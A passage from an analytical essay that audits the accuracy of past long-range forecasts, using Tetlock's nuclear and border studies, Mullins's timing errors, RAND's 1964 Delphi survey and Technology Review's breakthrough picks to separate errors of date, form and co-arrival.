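In 2019 Muehlhauser knew of no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems. The closest was the Expert Political Judgment project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from political experts. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

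Muehlhauser looked up the project's scores and found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had expected. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

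The project also included longer forecasts, which nobody could finish scoring until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country on a list of suspects would openly declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the 47 participants counted as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders.

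The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline forecaster always says 0%. The other always gives the true frequency of change, which no real forecaster could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Always 0% | Always the true frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
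| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the proliferation experts' forecasts had half the error of the better baseline. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the others, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference, and both groups only narrowly beat the better baseline at 25 years.

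These data also show that a plain hit rate can mislead. If every forecast above 50% counts as a yes and every one below as a no, the proliferation experts were right 96% of the time and the border experts 90%. But someone who always said no would have been right about 92% and 87% of the time. The border experts made 25% fewer errors than that person would have made on the same questions. The non-experts on proliferation made only about 8% fewer, even though their hit rate, at 94%, was higher than the border experts'.

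Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. They chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The forecasters worked fast and could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

The evidence on proliferation is even thinner than it looks. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's 1998 tests came straight after India's. The researchers' main comparison of experts with non-experts treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate observations, although all the successes come from those three countries. Luck could therefore explain more of the experts' lead than the statistics suggest. However, the experts gave higher probabilities than the non-experts to all three countries and lower ones to most of the rest. Their biggest mistake was giving Iran a 52% probability.

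Tetlock's study is still good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. It gives less support to the idea that old technology forecasts can teach us much, because Tetlock fixed the wording, asked for probabilities and chose questions with base rates before anyone answered, and an auditor can't do that for a book from 1967. A 2022 forecasting tournament that included questions about AI also provides probabilities and baselines.

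### Which comparisons are still possible

The obstacles Muehlhauser describes are most damaging to an overall verdict such as "fine" or "poor". Some of them matter much less for learning how forecasts failed. An auditor can see that the video telephone came late and on a different device without knowing how confident AT&T was, what incentives its officials had or how well random guessing would have scored. The auditor can also work out what share of the failures were timing errors without a record of the forecasts that succeeded.

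Vague wording is also a problem. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast could therefore be scored as a hit or as a timing error. Forecasts that nobody can check could also distort the share of each kind of error, if one kind is harder to document than the others.

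Forecasts in different fields can be compared when the same judges score all of them, since a lenient judge will probably be lenient in every field. Albright (2002) audited Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Open Philanthropy lists the best-rated forecasts, which include cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated include human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

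The computing forecasts may have been easier. Albright notes that the trends towards more capable and cheaper computers were already apparent in 1967, which is a good reason not to credit Kahn and Wiener with special insight into computers. But a planner mostly wants to know where forecasts are reliable, and a steady trend is useful for that even if the forecasters had no special insight. The wording of the forecasts is a harder problem, because "pervasive business use" is much easier to satisfy than hibernation for months.

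Tetlock's two subjects, nuclear proliferation and borders, allow a fairer comparison, which his team revisited in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators. They measured the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. As forecasts went from 5 to 25 years ahead, scores on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. Scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. One commentator, Daniel Treisman, thinks scores fell more on borders because building a bomb has well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many local reasons. His explanation seems plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on only two subjects.

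The old records are least useful for studying errors about which developments arrive together, because forecasters seldom wrote down how one development depended on another. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast objects to yes-or-no marking for a similar reason. In 1990 the scholar John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast considers the forecast quite accurate, but it should not be marked right or wrong, because the condition never held and nobody can know what would have happened if it had.

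Asking for probabilities does not solve this, because forecasters who make different mistakes can receive the same score. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and then a 20% chance of getting them. Both therefore forecast 18% and receive the same Brier score. The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so the first was badly wrong about its survival and the second about its weapons.

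## Whether the forecasts failed on dates

A hit rate counts a forecast as a failure whether the technology arrives ten years late or never arrives. The difference matters because a late arrival may upset a plan, but the plan is pointless if the technology never arrives. Mullins recorded the year in which each forecast event happened, if it had happened, so her data can separate late events from those that had not happened.

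Of the 435 forecasts her team settled, 152 (35%) came true within the team's 30% window. For technology alone, the figure was 47 of 128 (37%). The technology figure may be slightly too low, because the successes in her table of subjects add up to 147, five fewer than the overall total.

Of the 283 failed forecasts, 96 came true at the wrong time and 187 had not come true when Mullins's researchers last checked, mostly in 2017 or 2018. Mullins didn't publish this breakdown, but it can be calculated from her tables. She calculated date errors for 236 forecasts whose events had happened, and 152 of those were successes, which leaves 84 that came true at the wrong time. The other 12 were outliers she had excluded because they missed by more than 23 years.

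| Method | Forecasts | True within the window | True at another time | Not true at last check | Ever true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 38 (48%) | 16 | 26 | 68% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 (41%) | 11 | 11 | 70% |
| Models | 109 | 41 (38%) | 23 | 45 | 59% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 40 (30%) | 29 | 64 | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 (16%) | 12 | 39 | 36% |
| Other | 15 | 8 (53%) | 5 | 2 | 87% |
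| All | 435 | 152 (35%) | 96 | 187 | 57% |

About a third of the failures were timing errors, and in the other two-thirds the event had not happened at all. Forgiving every timing error would raise the success rate from 35% to 57%. This 22-point gain is close to the roughly 18 points that leniency on dates could explain in Kurzweil's scores.

These figures mix technology with population, energy and economics. Among the first 60 of the 128 technology forecasts in her spreadsheet, 21 came true within the window, 13 at another time and 26 had not come true. These proportions are almost the same as for the whole collection. But 56 of the 60 come from two documents, NASA's 1975 forecast of space technology and RAND's 1964 survey of experts, so they may not be typical of technology forecasts.

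### How firm the split is

The researchers left 326 of the 761 usable forecasts unsettled because they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if all of those failed, to 63%, if all of them succeeded, though neither extreme is likely. The unsettled forecasts could also change the mix of failures. The researchers may have given up more often on forecasts of inventions that never appeared, since these leave little to document. In that case, timing errors would be less than a third of the failures.

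Some of the 96 timing errors are also doubtful. Mullins read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain date, and Open Philanthropy lists some odd results of this rule. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in employment at 55.2% in 1990. The actual share was 58.5%. It had reached 55% in 1985, so the team recorded the forecast as five years off and marked it a failure. Most people would say the forecaster got the year right and the number slightly wrong.

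NASA's forecast of the antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985 scored even worse. The team found that the stations already had those antennas by 1972, three years before the forecast, and recorded an error of 13 years. But NASA was presumably describing the equipment the stations would have in 1985, not predicting when they would first have it.

The count of 187 is provisional too, since a forecast that had not come true by 2017 may have done so since. RAND's panel expected automatic translation with correct grammar between 1971 and 1996, and the team marked it as not achieved when it last checked in 2017. Language models now routinely translate with correct grammar, so today the forecast would count as a timing error of about forty years. NASA's forecast of cheap, reusable heavy rockets that land vertically was already close to coming true in 2018. The team found that such a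 rocket existed but had not yet been shown to be cheap.

Other forecasts can never come true at a later date. NASA expected an improved Space Shuttle to cost $180 per kilogram to fly in 2000, but the last shuttle flew in 2011 and the cost never came near that. When a forecast said something would still be the case in a given year and it wasn't, the team's rule was not to look for another date.

Still, about 46 of the 187 forecasts would have to come true before timing errors made up half of the failures. Some have probably come true since 2018, but 46 seems high.

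### Early and late

Mullins measured date errors by subtracting the forecast year from the year the event happened, and she calls the result the signed temporal forecast error. A negative error means that the event came sooner than forecast. In 1975 NASA forecast that by 2000 at least one link between satellites in the American space programme would be optical. The first such link came in 2007, so the error is +7 years. That is within 30 per cent of the 25 years between the forecast and its target date, or 7.5 years, so the forecast just counts as a success.

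When a forecaster gave a range of years, the scorer measured the error from the midpoint, which can make it look larger than it was. NASA expected satellite communication to pass a gigabit per second between 1975 and 2000. This happened in 2010, ten years after the range ended, but the recorded error is 22.5 years.

The signed error averages about −1 year across the 236 dated forecasts. Ignoring the sign, the average miss is about six years, which is respectable given that most of the forecasts looked more than twenty years ahead. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to put an event too early as too late. Her earlier paper with Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), had reached the same conclusion.

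The average date error includes only events that have happened. A forecast for 2000 that was still unfulfilled in 2018 was at least 18 years late, but it is left out. The average therefore doesn't show that a planner can treat a predicted date as the middle of a range and expect the errors to cancel out. If forecasters expect ten inventions in 1990, and four arrive in 1987 while the other six never do, the average error is −3 years. The forecasters look slightly too cautious, although they were too optimistic about most of the inventions.

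NASA's 1975 document shows how much difference this makes. Mullins's team settled 37 of its forecasts.

| What happened to NASA's forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| Already true when NASA made the forecast | 5 |
| Came true afterwards, before the forecast date | 6 |
| Came true on the forecast date | 3 |
| Came true after the forecast date | 12 |
| Not true at the last check | 11 |

Among the 26 forecasts that came true, 11 were early and 12 were late, a nearly even split. Including those that had not come true, 11 were early and 23 were late or unfulfilled.

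Even the count of 11 early events is too high, because five of them had happened before NASA made the forecast and so can't show that technology moved faster than NASA expected. One was the commercial introduction of simple robots, which NASA expected in the 1990s. The team dated it to 1961, when General Motors began using robots to make cars, but NASA must have had something more capable in mind. Without those five, 23 events were late or missing and 6 were early. The average error of the forecasts that came true also changes, from about 20 months early to about three years late.

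The other technology forecasts in the first part of the spreadsheet fit this pattern. Among all 60, only seven failed by coming true too early, and six of those had already come true when the forecast was made. The seventh was a RAND forecast about searching legal documents by computer. The team dated this ability to 1970, one year before the panel's range began.

Some forecasts could not have been early or late, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Open Philanthropy points out that many of these received an error of exactly zero, which makes the dates look more accurate than they were. The average also leaves out 12 outliers. Nine of them came true before the forecast date, five of those before anyone had made the forecast. Putting the outliers back would move the average from about −1 to −1.8 years and make the forecasters look even more cautious,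 largely because of events that had already happened when they were forecast.

The team also got at least one date wrong. NASA forecast that in 2000 the United States would be able to land a payload on Mars. The spreadsheet dates this ability to the 1997 Pathfinder mission, but Viking 1 landed there in 1976. With the correct date, the forecast would be off by 24 years and fail under the 30% rule, even though NASA was right that the United States would have the ability in 2000.

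Of the 23 NASA forecasts that missed their dates, 12 had come true by the time the team last checked. This is one document about one field, but it suggests that a missed date alone is a poor reason to conclude that a technology will never arrive or that it will arrive soon.

### RAND's panel of experts

The worst results in the table come from expert opinion, nearly all of them from a single study. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (RAND, 1964) used a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The survey had 82 respondents, about half of them unconnected with RAND and six of them European. Their forecasts covered subjects such as automation, space and scientific breakthroughs, and many gave a range of years.

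Mullins's team judged 61 forecasts from the report and found 11 successes, or 18%. She classed one of the 61 as a scenario. Her expert opinion category consists of the other 60 and one forecast from an American intelligence report.

The 19 events used to calculate the experts' date errors came about six years earlier than forecast, on average. This doesn't show that experts generally underestimate progress, because the average leaves out the 39 of 61 expert forecasts that had not come true half a century later. The panel underestimated progress on a minority of developments and was too hopeful about most of the rest. Some of the early arrivals had also happened before the survey. For example, the team dated cheap oral contraceptives to 1963, a year before RAND published its forecast of them.

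Fye and colleagues had judged experts more favourably. In their data, expert methods produced the highest number of forecasts whose events had happened, while quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. They concluded that expert methods are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. A forecaster could apply this by asking experts which AI abilities to expect and using trends to estimate when they will arrive.

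The 2018 data support only half of that claim. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate on dates, missing by an average of 5.4 years, compared with 10 for expert forecasts. But only 36% of the expert forecasts had ever come true, the lowest share among the five main methods, compared with 68% of the quantitative ones.

The two studies may disagree because their experts answered different kinds of questions. RAND's panel considered remote possibilities such as weather control and laboratories in deep space. Half of the quantitative forecasts in the 2018 study come from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Populations change slowly, so a panel of experts might have forecast them well too.

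Mullins compared the success rates of expert opinion and quantitative trends and found that a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and it can't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the documents that used it. Among the three documents that used quantitative trends, the success rate was 68% for a NASA study, 43% for the population report and 20% for a report on agriculture. This spread is wider than the overall gap between the two methods, so the results are a weak reason to prefer one method over the other.

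### Whether every method beat guessing

Mullins's figures don't show that expert opinion did better than uninformed guesses, although she reports that all the methods did. The experts' success rate was 17% once the outliers were removed, below the 21% she calculated for guessing. As she correctly notes, the shortfall was not statistically significant.

She tests the assumption that a method succeeds at least 21% of the time, and rejects it only if the results are too poor to be plausible bad luck. The experts succeeded in 10 of 58 forecasts. Someone with a true success rate of 21% would do that badly or worse about 30% of the time, so she would not reject the assumption. But the assumption includes doing exactly as well as guessing, as well as doing better, so someone who was guessing would usually pass the test too.

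To show that experts beat guessing, she would have needed to assume they didn't, then find results too good to be luck. The experts had 10 successes in 58 forecasts. A guesser with a 21% chance on each forecast would do at least that well about 80% of the time, so the experts' results are no evidence of skill on this measure. Nor are the results for source analysis, which had one success in eight. The four other main methods pass this test comfortably. Even for scenarios, the weakest of them, a guesser would do as well less than 1% of the time.

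An appendix to the study reports another version of the test, in which the experts succeeded 9 times in 61, and gives a probability of 0.04. That would ordinarily mean the experts did significantly worse than guessing. But with a 21% guessing rate, the correct probability is about 0.15, so that conclusion would also be wrong.

The 21% is questionable, as Muehlhauser thought. Mullins assumed an event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year span, calculated the chance that it would fall inside the allowed window, and averaged the results for forecasts from 1 to 36 years ahead. But her study contains no forecasts shorter than ten years, and including them lowers the average because their windows are narrower. Averaging from 10 to 36 years gives about 25%. The success of scenarios is less impressive against that figure, since a guesser with a 25% chance on each forecast would match their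 success about one time in fifteen.

On the other hand, her model assumes that the event will happen within the 59 years. Many of the events on the actual list didn't, so someone guessing dates for that list would have scored lower than the model implies. These two faults bias the model's score in opposite directions, and the study gives no good way to tell which is larger.

### Whether longer forecasts did worse

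In the 2018 study, forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded as often as those ten years ahead. This seems to be the study's most encouraging finding for long-range forecasting, but the window for success grows with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. The last column below uses Mullins's own guessing model, averaged over each group of horizons up to 36 years.

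| Years ahead | Successes | Success rate | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest forecasts did only slightly better than guessing. The guessing model has faults, and some forecasters gave their own ranges, but the faults would have to be large to explain the difference. The success rates were probably equal because the scoring rule became more lenient for longer forecasts at about the same pace as their accuracy in years got worse. A thirty-year forecast is much worse than a ten-year one for someone who needs to know the year to within three years.

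This makes the result easier to reconcile with Fye and colleagues, who found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Of the nine characteristics they examined, only time horizon and forecasting method had a significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the first round of that research had 310 verified forecasts. A 2012 extension for the American defence department extracted 2,279 forecasts, verified 1,055 of them, and again found that short-term forecasts were the most accurate.

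Those studies covered only technology and included forecasts that looked only a few years ahead, while the 2018 study began at ten years. If accuracy declines mostly in the first decade, the 2018 study would have missed most of the decline. The earlier researchers probably used the same proportional window, since the 2018 team adopted their methods. If so, short-range forecasts did better despite having less room for error, and the success rates understate their advantage.

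Mullins also tried to predict the size of a forecast's date error from its method, subject, length and origin, and reports that no combination worked. But she required a model to explain at least 80% of the variation, a very high standard for anything involving human affairs. A model that explained 20% could still have been useful to a planner, and the study doesn't rule one out.

The subject of a forecast may affect its accuracy more than these averages suggest. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, as Albright had found for computing, but they could not explain why from their data. NASA's 1975 document includes a group of six forecasts about robots, all of which came true. One was for simple robots that already existed, one came true within its window, and the other four came true between 5 and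 13 years late. RAND's panel was much less successful with more ambitious machines. Household robots able to do many jobs, and automatic diagnosis that did more than offer a doctor a second opinion, still did not exist when the team last checked, decades after the panel had expected them.

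## Whether they failed on the form the technology took

Mullins's figures separate technologies that arrived late from those that had not arrived at all. They don't show how many arrived in a different form from the one forecast, as the video telephone did.

In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that past futurists had been fairly accurate about what would be technically feasible, though often too optimistic about dates. He also wrote that they had shown little ability to predict which feasible inventions would make commercial sense or become popular, or how those inventions would affect society in the long run. If he is right, forecasts should often be wrong about the form a technology takes, since that depends heavily on what people will buy.

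He called these claims impressions, formed by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention. He said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

### Feasible inventions and popular ones

Muehlhauser's comparison favours forecasts of feasibility. A claim that something is feasible is hard to refute, because engineers may still build it, whereas a forecast that a product will sell can be proved wrong within a few years. He also excludes forecasts that grossly violate known physics, which removes some of the worst mistakes about feasibility. Where nobody has yet shown whether a technology is possible, he goes by where informed opinion is heading, so he leaned towards crediting the people who had expected artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. That judgement has held up well, but informed opinion is not an independent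 check on a forecast.

A reader of the article offered the airship as an example. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century, a prototype flew in the middle of the nineteenth, and factories were building airships just before the First World War. Forecasters were right about the machine but mostly wrong about its uses. Airships could not capture cities or sink navies because of details such as wind drag and frame strength.

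Experts in RAND's 1964 survey also found it harder to judge whether people would accept a technology than whether it was feasible. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) says that the population panel agreed much more about when birth control would be available than about how widely people would accept it. The survey projected a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000. Cheap oral contraceptives already existed in 1964, but the population still passed 6 billion. The estimate also depended on death rates and food supply, so contraception explains only part of the miss.

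*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) counted the outcomes of 1,556 predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which agrees with the gap in Arb's marks for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

Wise's result supports Muehlhauser on social effects, but it doesn't show whether forecasters knew which inventions would sell. It also gives little reason to expect that specialists would know, because accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

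### Forty breakthroughs and their markets

Picks by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* allow a more direct test of what sold. Its editors, with advice from experts, chose ten "breakthrough technologies" in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of all 40. Sales are a fair measure because the editors had promised a "profound impact on the economy and on how we live and work".

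| Annual sales, mostly in 2015 | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Biometrics, power grid control, distributed storage |
| $1–10 billion | 8 | Natural language processing, synthetic biology |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 | Quantum cryptography, brain-machine interfaces |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Nanowires, airborne networks |
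| Too vague to measure | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

Only four of the 40 technologies had passed $10 billion in sales. Funk compares this 10% with the score of more than 40% that Albright gave Kahn and Wiener, but Albright did not require an innovation to reach any particular market size. Funk's figure also depends on the sales threshold he chose. Among the 33 technologies with sales data, 12% passed $10 billion, 36% passed $1 billion and 58% passed $100 million.

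Eight products the magazine never chose also passed $10 billion. Smartphones were the largest, at $400 billion, and the others included cloud computing, tablet computers and social networking. Many of the editors' choices were research fields or laboratory techniques, while companies built the products they missed from cheaper chips, memory, screens and internet connections. Funk therefore advises forecasters to watch which components are improving fastest and work out what products they will make affordable. The advice is sensible, but he derived it from the successes it explains, and some of the failures, such as universal memory, were electronic too. Funk leaves it to others to test the idea on new forecasts.

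Funk checked the magazine's choices only 10 to 15 years later, so some of the failures may turn out to be timing errors. The oldest choices, from 2001, account for three of the six largest markets. Funk argues in response that a forecast with a longer horizon would be of little use to people deciding what to fund.

His count also depends on how much difference in form he allows. To find sales of data mining he searched for "big data", and for power grid control he searched for "smart grid". He was stricter about the products the magazine missed, dating the smartphone to the iPhone and the e-book to the Kindle, both from 2007, because he looked for the form that eventually succeeded. Companies had sold earlier versions of both before 2003.

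He counted cloud computing and the Internet of Things as missed. However, the editors had chosen grid computing, which also lets people use the power of distant machines, and wireless sensor networks, which do part of what the Internet of Things does. If he had accepted both as close enough, the magazine would have had six successes instead of four and six omissions instead of eight.

### Four forecasts from 1964

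Follow-ups of Delphi surveys could in principle show how often experts get the form wrong. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecasts now looked over-optimistic. But a forecast can be over-optimistic because the technology came late, never came, or came and didn't sell, so this finding doesn't show how often the experts got the form wrong. Muehlhauser lists a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente among the audits he couldn't learn much from because of their limitations.

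Mullins's team found that only 11 of 61 forecasts from RAND's 1964 survey came true on time, but that figure doesn't show which part of a forecast went wrong. A judge can find out by coding each forecast for its function (what people would be able to do), its device, its route (the technical method) and its use (who would do what with it). The four forecasts below are illustrations and may not be typical of the survey.

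| Forecast | Function | Device | Route | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central data store with wide access | Achieved | Different: millions of linked computers | Different: linking stores, not building one | Achieved |
| Machine with an IQ score above 150 | Very probably achieved, late | Achieved: a computer | None named | None named |
| Newspapers printed in the home | Achieved, without the printing | Different: a screen | Different: digital text, not facsimile | Achieved |
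| Robots for refuse, housework and sewers | Partly achieved | Partly achieved | None named | Mostly sewers and floors |

The forecast described a "central" data store, and the internet does not match that part of the description. The web became public in 1991, and its pages sit on separate computers all over the world.

A judge could also compare the forecast with Dialog, a database search service that the aerospace company Lockheed began selling in 1972. Lockheed kept the databases in one place, and Dialog matches the forecast's device, route and date range of 1971 to 1991, but its customers were mostly librarians and researchers. A judge who picks Dialog would therefore count the forecast as a success with few users, rather than the configuration error it is when compared with the web.

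The second forecast is clearer in the original survey than in later audits. Muehlhauser found the phrase "high-IQ machines" too vague to score, but it comes from a chapter in which Gordon and Helmer summarised the results. They had asked the experts about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". They explained that comprehending meant responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, so a machine that was good only at IQ tests would count.

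Today's AI models answer such questions and solve much harder problems, so this forecast has very probably come true. The panel's median date was 1990, so its timing was off by decades.

The experts were first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter answered "never". After Gordon and Helmer replaced this question with the IQ test and then explained what they meant by "comprehending", the middle half of the answers narrowed to between 1984 and 2000. They present this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement, and it may be, but the experts were also answering a much easier question. Gordon and Helmer admit that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and say that precise wording would often have been too legalistic for respondents to tolerate.

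The newspaper forecast is the clearest configuration error of the four. The panel expected a machine in the home to print newspapers and magazines from a transmitted facsimile. People did stop waiting for the paper to be delivered, but they read it on screens instead of printing it at home. Radio stations had tried sending newspapers by facsimile in the late 1930s, but the idea never became popular. The panel picked a feasible device that few people wanted, which is the kind of mistake Muehlhauser describes.

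The last forecast was for widespread robot services "for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors". Sewer crews send wheeled cameras down pipes, but a person usually steers them. Refuse lorries have mechanical arms but also have drivers. Household robots mostly clean floors and mow lawns. Other technologies don't do most of what the panel expected from robots at home either, so the forecast fails even if they are counted.

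### Routes in old forecasts of AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They expected programs to use rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, much as people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It had some chess knowledge built in, but relied on special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second.

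Simon and Newell's chess forecast, judged by its wording alone, was about thirty years early. Their reasons for it were also wrong about which method would succeed, and this error mattered more for predicting what else computers would do. They hoped that heuristics would work on many kinds of problem, but Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess.

Forecasts of machine translation went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 researchers from IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences with six rules of grammar and a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought working translation in several languages might be three to five years away. The approach required linguists to write more rules and longer dictionaries until the program covered the whole language. Good translation came about half a century later, from programs that learned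 from large collections of human translations. Language models then became good translators after training mostly on ordinary text.

RAND's panel didn't say how its automatic translators would work, so its forecast couldn't be wrong about the method. A forecast that leaves out the method can be wrong in fewer ways, but it is less useful to anyone deciding which research to fund.

In 2004, *Technology Review*'s editors included universal translation, which is a function, and Bayesian machine learning, which is a technical route, in their list of breakthroughs. Funk could not score either in 2017 because he found no market data for them. Translation now looks like a good choice of function. Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, remain useful, but the large advances in language came from neural networks. Sales figures would not have shown this difference between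 function and route even if Funk had found them.

### How much difference in form to forgive

Almost any forecast can be counted as correct if a judge ignores the form the technology took and considers only its function. RAND's science panel considered the use of telepathy in communications, and text messaging fulfils that forecast if the function is sending someone a silent message from a distance. The survey's summary for 2000 also included a universal language that would evolve through automated communication. Translation programs fulfil that one if the function is understanding foreigners. Kott and Perconti found that 89% of the forecasts in their audit passed an even looser test, which was whether the forecast pointed research in a fruitful direction.

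Lenient scoring also gives good and mediocre forecasters the same mark. American Heritage describes a volume of American predictions from the 1890s in which most of the writers expected faster transport, mainly steam trains going more than a hundred miles an hour. William Peffer, a senator from Kansas, predicted that men would "navigate the air", and hardly anyone else foresaw flight. Lenient scoring would count them all as right because travel did get faster, though anyone could have guessed that from the trend.

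But a judge can be too strict about the form a technology took. A librarian in 1964 who believed the forecast of a central data store would have prepared for readers to look things up from a distance, which would have been wise wherever the data were kept. An investor who relied on the same forecast and paid for one enormous store might have lost the money. The judge therefore needs to decide whose decisions the score is meant to inform.

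A reasonable rule is for the auditor to write down the predicted function in the forecaster's own words before considering any outcome, and to list separately any device, route or use the forecaster named. The forecast then counts as a configuration error only if people couldn't perform that function when the forecast was made but later could. Each outcome can justify classing only one forecast as a configuration error. The auditor reports these errors separately and does not count them as hits.

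Under this rule, the forecast of a newspaper printed at home is a configuration error, and so is the forecast of a data store if the judge compares it with the web. The forecast of telepathy is a failure rather than a configuration error, because text messages are not telepathy. The forecast of a universal language is also a failure, because no such language appeared and translation programs already count towards the panel's forecast of automatic translators.

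The rule can't remove hindsight, because nobody who has used the web can read "central data storage facility" exactly as someone did in 1964. It would help to publish how much interpretation each forecast needed. Mullins had her researchers rate this on a five-point scale, from "all interpretation" to "no interpretation". To check one forecast about the energy used by automobiles, they had to count buses and trucks as automobiles. Reporting a separate hit rate for each point on the scale would show how much of the overall hit rate came from generous reading.

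There is a little evidence that reading forecasts generously doesn't raise their scores much. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. However, the government forecasts may have been harder to get right, in which case generous reading could have raised their scores to match the others.

Forecasters can avoid most of these arguments by specifying the form in advance. Readers of IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* could forecast whether Amazon would deliver its first package by unmanned aircraft by the end of 2017. The question specified the company, the device, the use and the date. The answer was yes, because Amazon made such a delivery in England in December 2016. But that answer was little help to a shop or courier firm that needed to know whether drones would become an ordinary way to send parcels.

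## Whether they misjudged which technologies would arrive together

A forecaster can get the date and form of one technology right and still be wrong about what else will exist by then. Several auditors have scored old forecasts separately by field. None of them set out to measure which technologies arrived together, but their results show whether progress came in every field, as many forecasters expected, or mostly in one.

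### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently rate the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed in 1967. On the five-point scale, 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true. The other ratings were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

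Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives the four items at each end of the ranking.

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
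| Many uses for lasers and masers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

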